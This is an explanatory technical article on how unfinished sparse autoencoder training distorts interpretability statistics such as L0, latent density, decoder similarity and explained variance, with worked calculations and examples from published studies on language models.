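# Diagnosing artefacts of poorly converged sparse autoencoder training

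## What a sparse autoencoder run produces and what it means for it to converge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties, called features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many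 neurons. Researchers use the autoencoder to try to find those directions.

Researchers then describe the model through statistics of the autoencoder: how many of its units are active, how often each one is active, and how much one layer differs from the next. These statistics depend on the training of both the language model and the autoencoder. If the autoencoder's training stopped too early, they may mostly reflect that incomplete training rather than the model. This can make every unit in a layer appear active, or make two layers appear different when only their autoencoders' training differed.

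### From activation vectors to latents

Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer (transformers are the architecture behind most language models) over 40 million passages, stored the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. They trained each autoencoder on just over 8 billion of these vectors without repeating any. This count, called the token budget, varies widely between studies. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a single autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

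For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents, and their number is the width. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction, and its dot product with the input is large when the input points that way. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the values to zero, and a latent is active on a token when its value stays above zero. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' columns in the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$. Some versions do not subtract $b_{dec}$ from the input before encoding.

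Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Sparsity does essential work here. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and with so many more latents than dimensions, countless combinations rebuild the same vector. A preference for few active latents selects among them.

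The weights start out random, and a number called the seed determines their values. So before the first update, most autoencoders contain no information about the model. But Stevens's *Training SAEs*, a collection of practical advice, recommends blending real activation vectors into the starting directions.

### What fixes the number of active latents

The common designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$, and this difference decides whether the number of active latents can drift during training.

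**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and the L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' values. The number of active latents depends on the balance between $\lambda$ and the reconstruction error rather than being set directly, and it can change throughout training. The decoder columns also need a fixed length of one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without changing the reconstructions.

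A **TopK** autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ chosen by the researcher. Every token therefore has $k$ active latents throughout training, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, though Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the same rule to a whole batch, so the autoencoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across $n$ tokens. This fixes the average number of active latents per token at $k$ during training but lets individual tokens differ. On the small language model GPT-2 Small, the number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the ranking, so the number of active latents depends on how well that threshold was estimated.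 In Stevens's code, the threshold is a running average that starts at zero, so an autoencoder saved very early can have far more active latents in evaluation than in training.

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pair it with a direct penalty on the number of active latents. As with ReLU, that number depends on $\lambda$ and on training, so reaching a target takes several attempts with different values of $\lambda$.

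A steady number of active latents is therefore weak evidence that a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder has converged, and no evidence that a TopK autoencoder has.

### The statistics

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Take an autoencoder with four latents and a text of ten tokens:

| Latent | Active on tokens | Density |
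|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 |
| D | none | 0 |

There are 13 activations over ten tokens, so L0 is 1.3, which is also the sum of the four densities. In general, L0 equals the width times the mean density. A TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ must therefore have a mean density of 64/16,384, or about 0.004, whatever model it was trained on. It also cannot have more than 640 latents with a density above 0.1, because their densities would add up to more than 64.

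A dense latent is one whose density exceeds a stated cut-off, which is 0.1 here unless a study uses another. A and B are dense, but C is not, because its density is exactly 0.1. Dense latents are rare in real autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06% of the latents were dense in an autoencoder with about 131,000, which is fewer than 80. A dead latent is one that has not been active over a stated number of tokens. Ten tokens are far too few to call D dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million, and even then a latent with a true density of one in ten million would have more than a one-in-three chance of never being active.

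Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation. Some studies report only the fraction on the right, as normalised error. A related measure, loss recovered, is how much of the language model's prediction quality remains when the reconstructions are put back into it.

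Comparing two autoencoders takes a different tool, because the order of the latents is arbitrary and latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Decoder similarity is, for each latent in run A, the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in run B. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The mean of these best matches is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

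$$MMCS(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{A}, d_j^{B}\big),$$

where $m$ is the width of A and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) used it to measure how well an autoencoder had recovered the known directions in artificial data.

The mean can hide a split between latents that match well and latents that don't. If four latents have best matches of 0.98, 0.96, 0.30 and 0.24, the MMCS is 0.62, which describes none of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found roughly this split in real runs, where one group of latents has close counterparts in the other run and another has only unrelated ones. Studies therefore often report the share of latents whose best match is above a cut-off, commonly 0.7.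 *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the mean and this share. It also reports a stricter share, which requires a latent to have the same partner whether the one-to-one pairing uses encoder or decoder directions. Even unrelated directions have a best match above zero, so each of these figures needs to be compared with a chance level.

### Three meanings of "converged"

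Convergence most often means that the loss has stopped falling. Gao and colleagues train one series of autoencoders until the loss settles to within a small tolerance, and they find that the number of tokens required grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Their fits are noisy, but the upward trend matters when comparing widths. By the smaller exponent, an autoencoder eight times as wide needs about three and a half times the tokens, so a study that trains both on the same number of tokens may be comparing a converged run with an unconverged one. Even careful published work can include runs that have not converged. Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, to this point, and in another series they sought the lowest error for a given amount of computation, whether or not the loss had settled.

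"Converged" can also mean that the activation statistics, meaning the densities and the numbers of dense and dead latents, no longer change from one checkpoint to the next. A flat loss curve does not show this, because the loss averages over tokens and rare latents contribute little to it. In a run of 500 million tokens, a latent with a density of 0.01 is active 5 million times, while one with a density of one in a million is active 500 times. A ReLU latent gets a learning signal from the reconstruction error only when it is active, so the two can be at very different stages of training when the loss stops falling. Decoder directions can also lag behind the reconstruction quality. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU autoencoder whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of its training, against 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had hardly turned from their random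 start by that point.

In the strictest sense, training has converged if a repeat run finds the same latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of latents were shared. With 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

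Too little training seems to explain part of the mismatch between runs, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised the overlap. But they attribute the lack of a universal set of latents to the loss function, which has many local optima, so training on more tokens may not bring two runs to the same latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in seed, and found that a latent had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time on average. This does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's percentage, because the model, the width and the matching rule all differ. An early research update, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, had speculated that latents which fail to recur were dead units or products of random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues' results cast doubt on this as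 a general explanation, because the latents that failed to recur in their runs lay in subspaces that did recur. This suggests that different runs divide the same region of activation space along different axes. A run can therefore have converged, as judged by its loss and activation statistics, and still learn latents that a run with another seed does not.

Agreement between two runs is informative only if they start from different seeds. Two barely trained autoencoders with the same seed will match almost perfectly because their weights have hardly changed from the same initial values.

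### Two kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved partway through training. An SAE checkpoint is a copy of the autoencoder. The language model under study stays the same throughout the autoencoder's training, so any differences between SAE checkpoints must come from the autoencoder. A model checkpoint is a copy of the language model, and researchers use these to study how a model develops. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for instance, uses TopK autoencoders to trace a language model's internal representations as it becomes bilingual. If researchers train a new autoencoder for each model checkpoint, both networks change between checkpoints, and either could cause a trend across them.

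### The central question

A statistic is a training artefact to the extent that it would change if only the autoencoder's training changed, while the model, layer and text stayed the same. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to settle this. The mean density of a TopK autoencoder is $k$ divided by the width for every model and layer, so it carries no information about either.

Telling a training artefact from a real property of the model usually takes experiments, and competent people can interpret the results differently. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents with densities around one in ten million, could interpret almost none of them, and thought the cluster appeared to be an artefact of autoencoder training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication they published alongside their own work, found a cluster of very rare latents in another one-layer model. Nearly all of them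 had the same encoder direction, and because that direction appeared again with other seeds, he took it as a sign of something true about the model. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a new seed changes the starting point but leaves the penalty, the architecture and the token budget unchanged, and any of these could produce the same cluster every time.

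## Why an unfinished autoencoder can show every feature as active

A ReLU autoencoder usually has the most active latents before training begins. When barely trained, it has thousands of latents active on each token, and often many latents active on nearly all tokens, regardless of the layer or model it is trained on. The random starting weights produce these counts, so a short calculation predicts most of the effect.

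### Half the latents are active before the first update

If all biases are zero, a latent with encoder direction $w$ has the value $w \cdot x$ before the ReLU on a token with activation vector $x$. The random starting distribution is usually symmetric, so $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, and they give $w \cdot x$ opposite signs. The latent is therefore active with probability one half, whatever $x$ is. With 16,384 latents, the number active on a token behaves like the number of heads in 16,384 coin tosses, with a mean of 8,192 and a standard deviation of 64.

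So L0 starts at half the autoencoder's width for every layer of every model. Doubling the width would double this starting value without providing any information about the model.

Some practitioners deliberately choose a different initial density. Stevens reports that the AI company Anthropic recommends setting the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at the start, because this helps prevent dead latents. That is a density of 0.01 in an autoencoder with a million latents, but 0.61 in one with 16,384, which is higher than the coin-toss value of 0.5.

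### Why some latents are active on almost every token

The coin-toss argument gives the number of latents active on a token, but it doesn't say whether the same latents are active on the next one. That depends on how much the activation vectors have in common. Write each vector as $x = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean over all tokens and $\delta$ is what distinguishes this token. Then

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot \delta.$$

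The first term is the same on every token, so a large positive value makes the latent active almost everywhere, and a large negative value makes it almost never active.

To see how many latents this affects, let $s$ be the root-mean-square distance of the vectors from their mean, and let $r = \|\mu\|/s$. Suppose that $\delta$ is normally distributed with equal spread in all $d$ dimensions, and that $w$ is a random direction of length one. Across tokens, $w \cdot \delta$ has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, $w \cdot \mu$ is close to normal with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, so it equals $t\,\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ for a standard normal $t$. A latent's density is the probability that the sum is positive:

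$$\text{density} = P\big(w \cdot \delta > -\,w \cdot \mu\big) = \Phi(r\,t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shape of the density histogram depends only on $r$:

| $r$ | Density above 0.99 | Density above 0.1 | Density below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 74% | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 22% |

With no shared mean, every latent has a density of one half. At $r = 1$ the densities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At $r = 3$ about 3,600 of 16,384 latents are active on more than 99% of tokens, and about as many are almost never active. L0 is 8,192 in every row, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

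This calculation is idealised. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few tokens can have vectors many times longer than the rest, which inflates $s$. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the histogram rather than a forecast for a particular layer.

Still, a large shared mean does occur in practice. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders on networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The shared offset made up 88 to 95% of each vector's length, which puts $r$ between about 1.9 and 3. They started from random directions and zero biases, so under the formula, between a tenth and just over a fifth of the latents would be active on almost every input at step zero. The offset also affected the trained autoencoders. No sparsity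 penalty they tried gave an autoencoder with around 50 active latents until they subtracted the mean from the data. Their encoder does not subtract the decoder bias from its input, so that bias could not cancel the offset.

If the encoder subtracts the decoder bias, initialising that bias to $\mu$ has the same effect as centring the data. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the term $w \cdot \mu$ then vanishes, so the offset doesn't make any latent dead at the start. By the same algebra, it doesn't make any latent permanently active at the start either. The paper uses the geometric median by default, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, because it works better than the mean on some models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also starts from the geometric median.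 Stevens starts the decoder bias at zero and lets it learn the mean during training, which is simpler, but the earliest checkpoints can still contain the offset.

Centring removes the extremes only. All the densities move to one half, and L0 stays at 8,192 until training lowers it.

### What lowers the counts, and when

In a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the sparsity term adds $\lambda$ to the gradient of a latent's encoder bias on each token where the latent is active, and nothing on the others. Each update therefore tends to lower a latent's bias more the more often the latent is active, unless the latent reduces the reconstruction error by enough to offset the penalty. The bias has to fall a long way, since a latent with normally distributed values reaches a density of 64/16,384 only when its bias is about 2.7 standard deviations below zero. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn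 Sparse Representation?* (2015) made the point that a unit whose input averages zero is sparse only if most samples fall below its threshold, so training has to adjust the encoder bias. The encoder directions also change during training, which usually makes the latents sparse sooner.

The autoencoder's weights change once per optimiser step, and the number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. Two runs with the same token budget but different batch sizes can therefore be at quite different stages of training.

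Most recipes also change the rules during the run. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a schedule that is typical enough to serve as an example. They trained four designs on three language models with budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size a run of 500 million tokens takes about 244,000 steps, which divide up as follows:

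| Phase | Steps | What a checkpoint from this phase reports |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up | 0 to 1,000 | Counts that still depend partly on the random start |
| No threshold tracking yet (BatchTopK) | 0 to 1,000 | In evaluation, an L0 based on a threshold that training has not set |
| k-annealing (TopK designs) | 0 to 2,441 | An L0 above the intended $k$ |
| Sparsity warm-up (penalised designs) | 0 to 5,000 | The L0 of a weaker penalty than the one in the paper |
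| Full-strength training | 5,000 to 195,000 | Counts that are still settling, especially for rare latents |
| Learning-rate decay | 195,000 to 244,000 | Counts close to the final ones |

Sparsity warm-up raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero. At step 1,000 of a linear 5,000-step warm-up, the penalty has a fifth of its final weight, so training has put little pressure on the autoencoder to be sparse. A high L0 at that point is expected and is almost no evidence about the finished run. k-annealing similarly introduces sparsity gradually in TopK designs, by starting with a large $k$ and reducing it to the target. Both phases are short. Sparsity warm-up ends after about 10 million tokens, or 2% of the 500 million, but logarithmically spaced checkpoints will include several from this phase.

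JumpReLU also has to learn its thresholds. Only values inside a narrow band around a threshold contribute to its gradient, and most values on most tokens lie outside that band, which is 0.001 wide in the settings of Ghosh and colleagues. Until the thresholds have risen, the autoencoder behaves much like a ReLU one. Their final values may depend less on the penalty than one would expect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on artificial data in which exactly 11 features were active on average, and L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

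Learning-rate decay shrinks the updates near the end of training, so biases and thresholds stop jittering from batch to batch. According to Stevens, Anthropic lowers the rate to zero over the last fifth of training, while OpenAI used no decay. A checkpoint saved late in training, before any decay, may therefore differ from the final autoencoder in one project and be nearly identical to it in another.

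L0 can also jump for a while in the middle of a run if the training recipe gives dead latents fresh weights at fixed points. A checkpoint saved during that time looks less converged than the one before it.

### Why a normal L0 proves little for TopK

Because TopK fixes L0, an untrained autoencoder of this kind never shows the most obvious symptom, unless the recipe anneals $k$.

The shared mean still affects the densities. At step zero with $k = 64$, TopK selects the 64 latents with the largest $w \cdot x$ for each token. If $\mu$ is large, the latents that happen to point along it are selected repeatedly. Under the same idealised assumptions, with 16,384 latents and $r = 3$, about 140 latents have a density above 0.1, while roughly 94% are active on fewer than one token in 10,000. An untrained TopK autoencoder can therefore look like a sparse one with a small group of dense latents. This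 makes the densities hard to interpret, because well-trained autoencoders also have small groups of dense latents, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that those reflect the model.

Fixing L0 also hides a badly chosen $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on artificial data that setting L0 above the true number of active features leads to latents that mix several features, even though the measured L0 is exactly what the researcher set. Gao and colleagues observed that latents become quite dense when L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector. This density results from the setting rather than from a short run.

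With BatchTopK, the symptom can return in evaluation. While the running threshold in Stevens's code is still zero, the evaluation code uses a plain ReLU, so the same untrained autoencoder has an L0 of 64 in training mode and about 8,192 in evaluation mode. Each training step then moves the threshold a fixed fraction of the way towards the smallest value that survived the selection in the current batch. If the fraction is 0.001 and this target stays constant, the threshold reaches 10% of it after 105 steps and 63% after 1,000. With normally distributed values, a threshold at 63% of its target lets through about 760 latents per token instead of the intended 64.

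Even a long run does not guarantee agreement between the two modes. For BatchTopK autoencoders with $k = 80$ on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, Ghosh and colleagues measured L0 values between 79 and 81 at every budget with randomly chosen training tokens. On the smaller Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents and the same $k$, they measured 352 at 5 million tokens and 268 at 500 million. The gap narrows with more data, so the budget seems to play some part, but it doesn't explain why L0 is still more than three times the intended value after 500 million tokens, and the tables don't identify another cause. A researcher who compared these two models by L0 alone could easily mistake a problem with the threshold for a difference in how the models represent text.

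### Active on every token, or active at least once

Saying that every feature in a layer is active can mean that each latent is active on nearly every token, which would be strange for a sparse autoencoder. It can also mean that each latent was active at least once in the sample, which is often expected of a healthy one.

The second count depends heavily on the sample size. A latent with density $p$ is active at least once in $N$ independent tokens with probability

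$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

A latent with density $p = 0.001$ has a more than 99.99% chance of being active at least once in $N = 10{,}000$ tokens. If all 16,384 latents have this density, L0 is only 16.4, but on average fewer than one latent goes unseen in the sample. Counting the latents that were ever active would therefore make this extremely sparse layer look fully active. At a density of 0.0001, the chance of seeing a latent in 10,000 tokens falls to 63%, and at 0.00001 to about 10%, but a sample of a million tokens raises both above 99.99%. Real samples need to be larger than the formula suggests because tokens in the same document are not independent, and a latent for a rare topic may be active many times in one text and never in the next thousand.

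*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a small transformer that plays Othello, counts a latent as active if it was active at least once in 50,000 inputs. Even by that generous standard, about 75% of the 1,024 latents in each autoencoder were dead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports the opposite result. Once a full window of 10 million tokens was available, fewer than 0.025% of latents had been inactive throughout the window at any logged point. The study reports L0 separately, which shows that almost all the latents were in use even though only a small share were active on each input.

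Confusion is more likely when a study treats the number of active latents as a property of the network it examines. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which studies a network that detects manipulated images, treats the number of active latents in a layer as an indication of the layer's effective dimensionality. Its autoencoders had far fewer active latents than the maximum, so the step-zero artefact is an unlikely explanation for that result. But the interpretation depends on training having finished. In an untrained ReLU autoencoder on centred data, every latent would be active within a few dozen tokens, so every layer would appear to have the maximum dimensionality. With an uncentred mean at $r = 3$, about 90% of latents would be active at least once in 10,000 tokens.

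A count of active latents is hard to interpret unless the author gives the density cut-off and the number of tokens. If one layer's count comes from 10,000 tokens and another's from a million, the second count will tend to be higher even when the latents in both autoencoders fire at identical densities.

### How far L0 moves between small and large budgets

The calculation at step zero says where the counts begin. To judge how long the artefact lasts, one needs runs that differ in length and little else, and the tables of Ghosh and colleagues come close to that. For ReLU autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they report these values of L0 for randomly sampled training data:

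| Penalty weight | 5M tokens | 50M tokens | 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1,400 | 1,347 | 1,290 |
| 0.015 | 997 | 961 | 914 |
| 0.020 | 600 | 590 | 564 |
| 0.030 | 270 | 279 | 271 |
| 0.040 | 158 | 166 | 163 |
| 0.060 | 83 | 85 | 84 |

At the two weakest penalties, L0 is about 9% higher with the smallest training budget than with the largest, but the three strongest penalties show no such excess. The step-zero artefact does not seem to explain the difference, because if activity were left over from the random start, more training should also have lowered L0 in wider autoencoders. With 65,536 latents, L0 is instead 6 to 20% lower at 5 million tokens than at 500 million for all six penalties. On Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, one ReLU autoencoder of that width had an L0 of 879 at 5 million tokens and 1,355 at 500 million.

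It is also unclear whether the small runs took fewer steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets and changed only the share of activations they retained, but also that training used each selected activation once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last only about 2,441 steps, or a hundredth of the full run, so the two statements conflict unless the batch size changed.

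Judging by the L0 values, the penalty very probably reached full strength in the small runs. After 2,441 steps, a linear 5,000-step warm-up would have brought it to only 49% of its final weight. The run with a nominal penalty of 0.030 would then have finished with an actual penalty just under 0.015, and its L0 should have been at least near the 914 that the long run with 0.015 reached. Its L0 was 270, almost exactly the value for the full budget. Either the small runs took more steps than the batch arithmetic allows, or the warm-up shrank along with the budget. Either way, the 9% excess is not good evidence of undertraining.

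The same table helps show how early in training the artefact occurs. If these autoencoders began with about 8,192 active latents, even those with the weakest penalty had completed 98% of the fall to their final L0 by the end of the 5-million-token run. An L0 near half the width therefore suggests a more serious problem than a modest token budget, such as a checkpoint from the first few thousand steps, a penalty that never switched on or a threshold that the evaluation code did not load. A mean density of 8%, however, can be the converged result of a weak penalty, as it was here at 500 million tokens.

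### Published cases

It is hard to find a report in which researchers discarded an autoencoder because nearly all its latents were active and traced the problem to unfinished training. Perhaps the failure is so obvious that people restart the run without reporting it. The closest case is the robot study by Ahmed and colleagues, who could not obtain a sparse autoencoder at any penalty. But subtracting the mean solved their problem, which suggests that the cause was the offset in the data rather than the length of training.

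The best-documented case of undertraining comes from a related kind of network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained small toy models to store artificial features in 20 hidden units, and measured how many features had a direction to themselves. With 20 features and 20 units, every feature should have its own direction. After 1,500 steps, 82% of the features in the sparsest setting appeared to share directions, which is impossible for a converged model. After 8,000 steps, none did. The shorter run had been long enough for common features but not for rare ones. The mistake was detectable because the right answer was known in advance. Researchers studying a real language model don't have that answer, so the 82% would have looked like a real result to them.

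Density can also remain high after training converges. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders from independent random starts on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Every run settled into a reproducible state with roughly ten times as many active latents as true features. The paper reports that the runs had converged, so longer training would not obviously have helped. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, even though most of the learned directions were far from the true ones, with median best cosines between 0.5 and 0.7.

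## How to measure reconstruction and what a threshold can show

Plascencia's runs show that a high reconstruction error can reveal a failed run, although a low one doesn't guarantee good latents. The error takes little effort to measure, but it is hard to decide how high it must be to indicate a failed run.

### Two measurements on held-out text

Both measurements use text that the autoencoder did not train on. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used more than a million tokens of such text. Normalised squared error is one minus explained variance, and computing it requires only the stored activation vectors.

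Loss recovered needs the language model itself, which has to process the same text three times. The first pass leaves the model unaltered and gives its average next-token loss, $H_{original}$. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. On the second pass the reconstructions replace the activation vectors at one layer, which gives $H_{SAE}$. On the third pass a constant vector replaces them, which gives $H_{ablated}$. Then

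$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{ablated} - H_{SAE}}{H_{ablated} - H_{original}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than the constant.

The constant can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation) or the mean activation (mean ablation). Suppose a model has an original loss of 3.0 and a loss of 3.2 with the SAE inserted. If zero ablation gives a loss of 12.0, loss recovered is 8.8/9.0, or 0.978. If mean ablation gives a loss of 7.0, loss recovered is 3.8/4.0, or 0.95. The same autoencoder produces both scores, and it raises the model's loss by 0.2 in each case.

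Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report both scores for autoencoders with an L1 penalty. These are some of their values for one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M:

| Model | Width | L0 | Squared error | Score, zero ablation | Score, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.631 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
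| GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.331 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2 Small | 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.210 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.144 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Pythia-410M | 8,192 | 51.0 | 0.030 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 43.2 | 0.024 | 0.983 | 0.979 |

The score's shortfall from 1 is about 1.5 times as large with mean ablation as with zero ablation on GPT-2 Small, but only about 1.2 times as large on Pythia, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other.

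Zero ablation makes high scores easy to reach in this part of a model, because replacing the activations with zeros ruins the predictions. Even the narrowest autoencoder in the table, which has no more latents than the activation vector has entries, scores 0.915. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 98.2% with their 16-million-latent autoencoder in place, but its loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

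### The same damage in different places

The ablation baseline also depends on where the autoencoder sits. Each transformer layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the loss of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, after zeroing each of these at four layers. From their figures one can calculate the score of an imaginary autoencoder that raises the loss by exactly 0.1 everywhere:

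| Layer | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 0.996 | −1.21 | −6.14 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.31 | −2.33 |
| 27 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.81 |

Zeroing the attention output at layer 13 raises the loss by only 0.014, so an autoencoder that raises it by 0.1 there gets a very negative score. Someone who judged training by these scores would conclude that the residual-stream autoencoder was excellent and the attention one was broken. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw increase in loss, which is comparable across the parts of one model. If all the autoencoders belong to the same part of the same layer, the choice of measure doesn't affect their ranking, because each measure is a linear rescaling of the others.

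Scores can exceed 1, as they did for the attention output at layer 27. The researchers found that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data and that replacing this output with its mean lowered the loss.

All these measures depend only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.4 before and after the replacement, the loss stays the same, even if the remaining probability has moved to different words. Gao and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two full sets of probabilities.

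### A few large activations can dominate the error

Normalised squared error avoids the ablation baseline but is sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine tokens each have a squared distance of 10 from the mean and a squared error of 3, while a tenth has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 10. Summing before dividing gives 37/10,090, which is an explained variance of 0.996. Dividing token by token and averaging the ratios gives an explained variance of 0.73, much closer to the 0.7 on the nine ordinary tokens.

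The forum note *PSA* points out that people call both of these quantities explained variance, and that the training library SAELens and the benchmark SAEBench use the average of ratios. Its author prefers to sum before dividing, because averaging the ratios gives extra weight to tokens near the mean. Both objections are fair, and a researcher can report both numbers. A wide gap between them is a sign that a few tokens dominate.

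In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) encountered the outlier problem in 844 published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and used trimmed means, which leave out the extreme tokens. They also divided each token's error by the squared length of its activation vector rather than by its squared distance from the mean. This makes the error look smaller when the activations share a large offset. With $r = 3$ in the notation of the previous section, the average squared length is ten times the variance, so an error of 30% of the variance becomes about 3%.

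Even after trimming, the error varied by layer. In Gemma 2 9B it rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, fell, and rose sharply again at the end. Autoencoders with more active latents had lower errors, but the pattern across layers was similar at every level of sparsity.

The size of the studied model may matter too. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that explained variance at middle layers can be higher in larger models even though the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions less well. It attributes this to growing activation variance. The source is a personal research log, so the finding needs replication.

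### The cut-offs that people state

Research papers mostly compare whole curves of reconstruction quality against L0, and explicit cut-offs are rare. The clearest ones come from a guide to SAELens by the AI company Nous Research, which gives targets of 80–95% for loss recovered and above 90% for explained variance. These look like rules of thumb, and neither works as a general standard.

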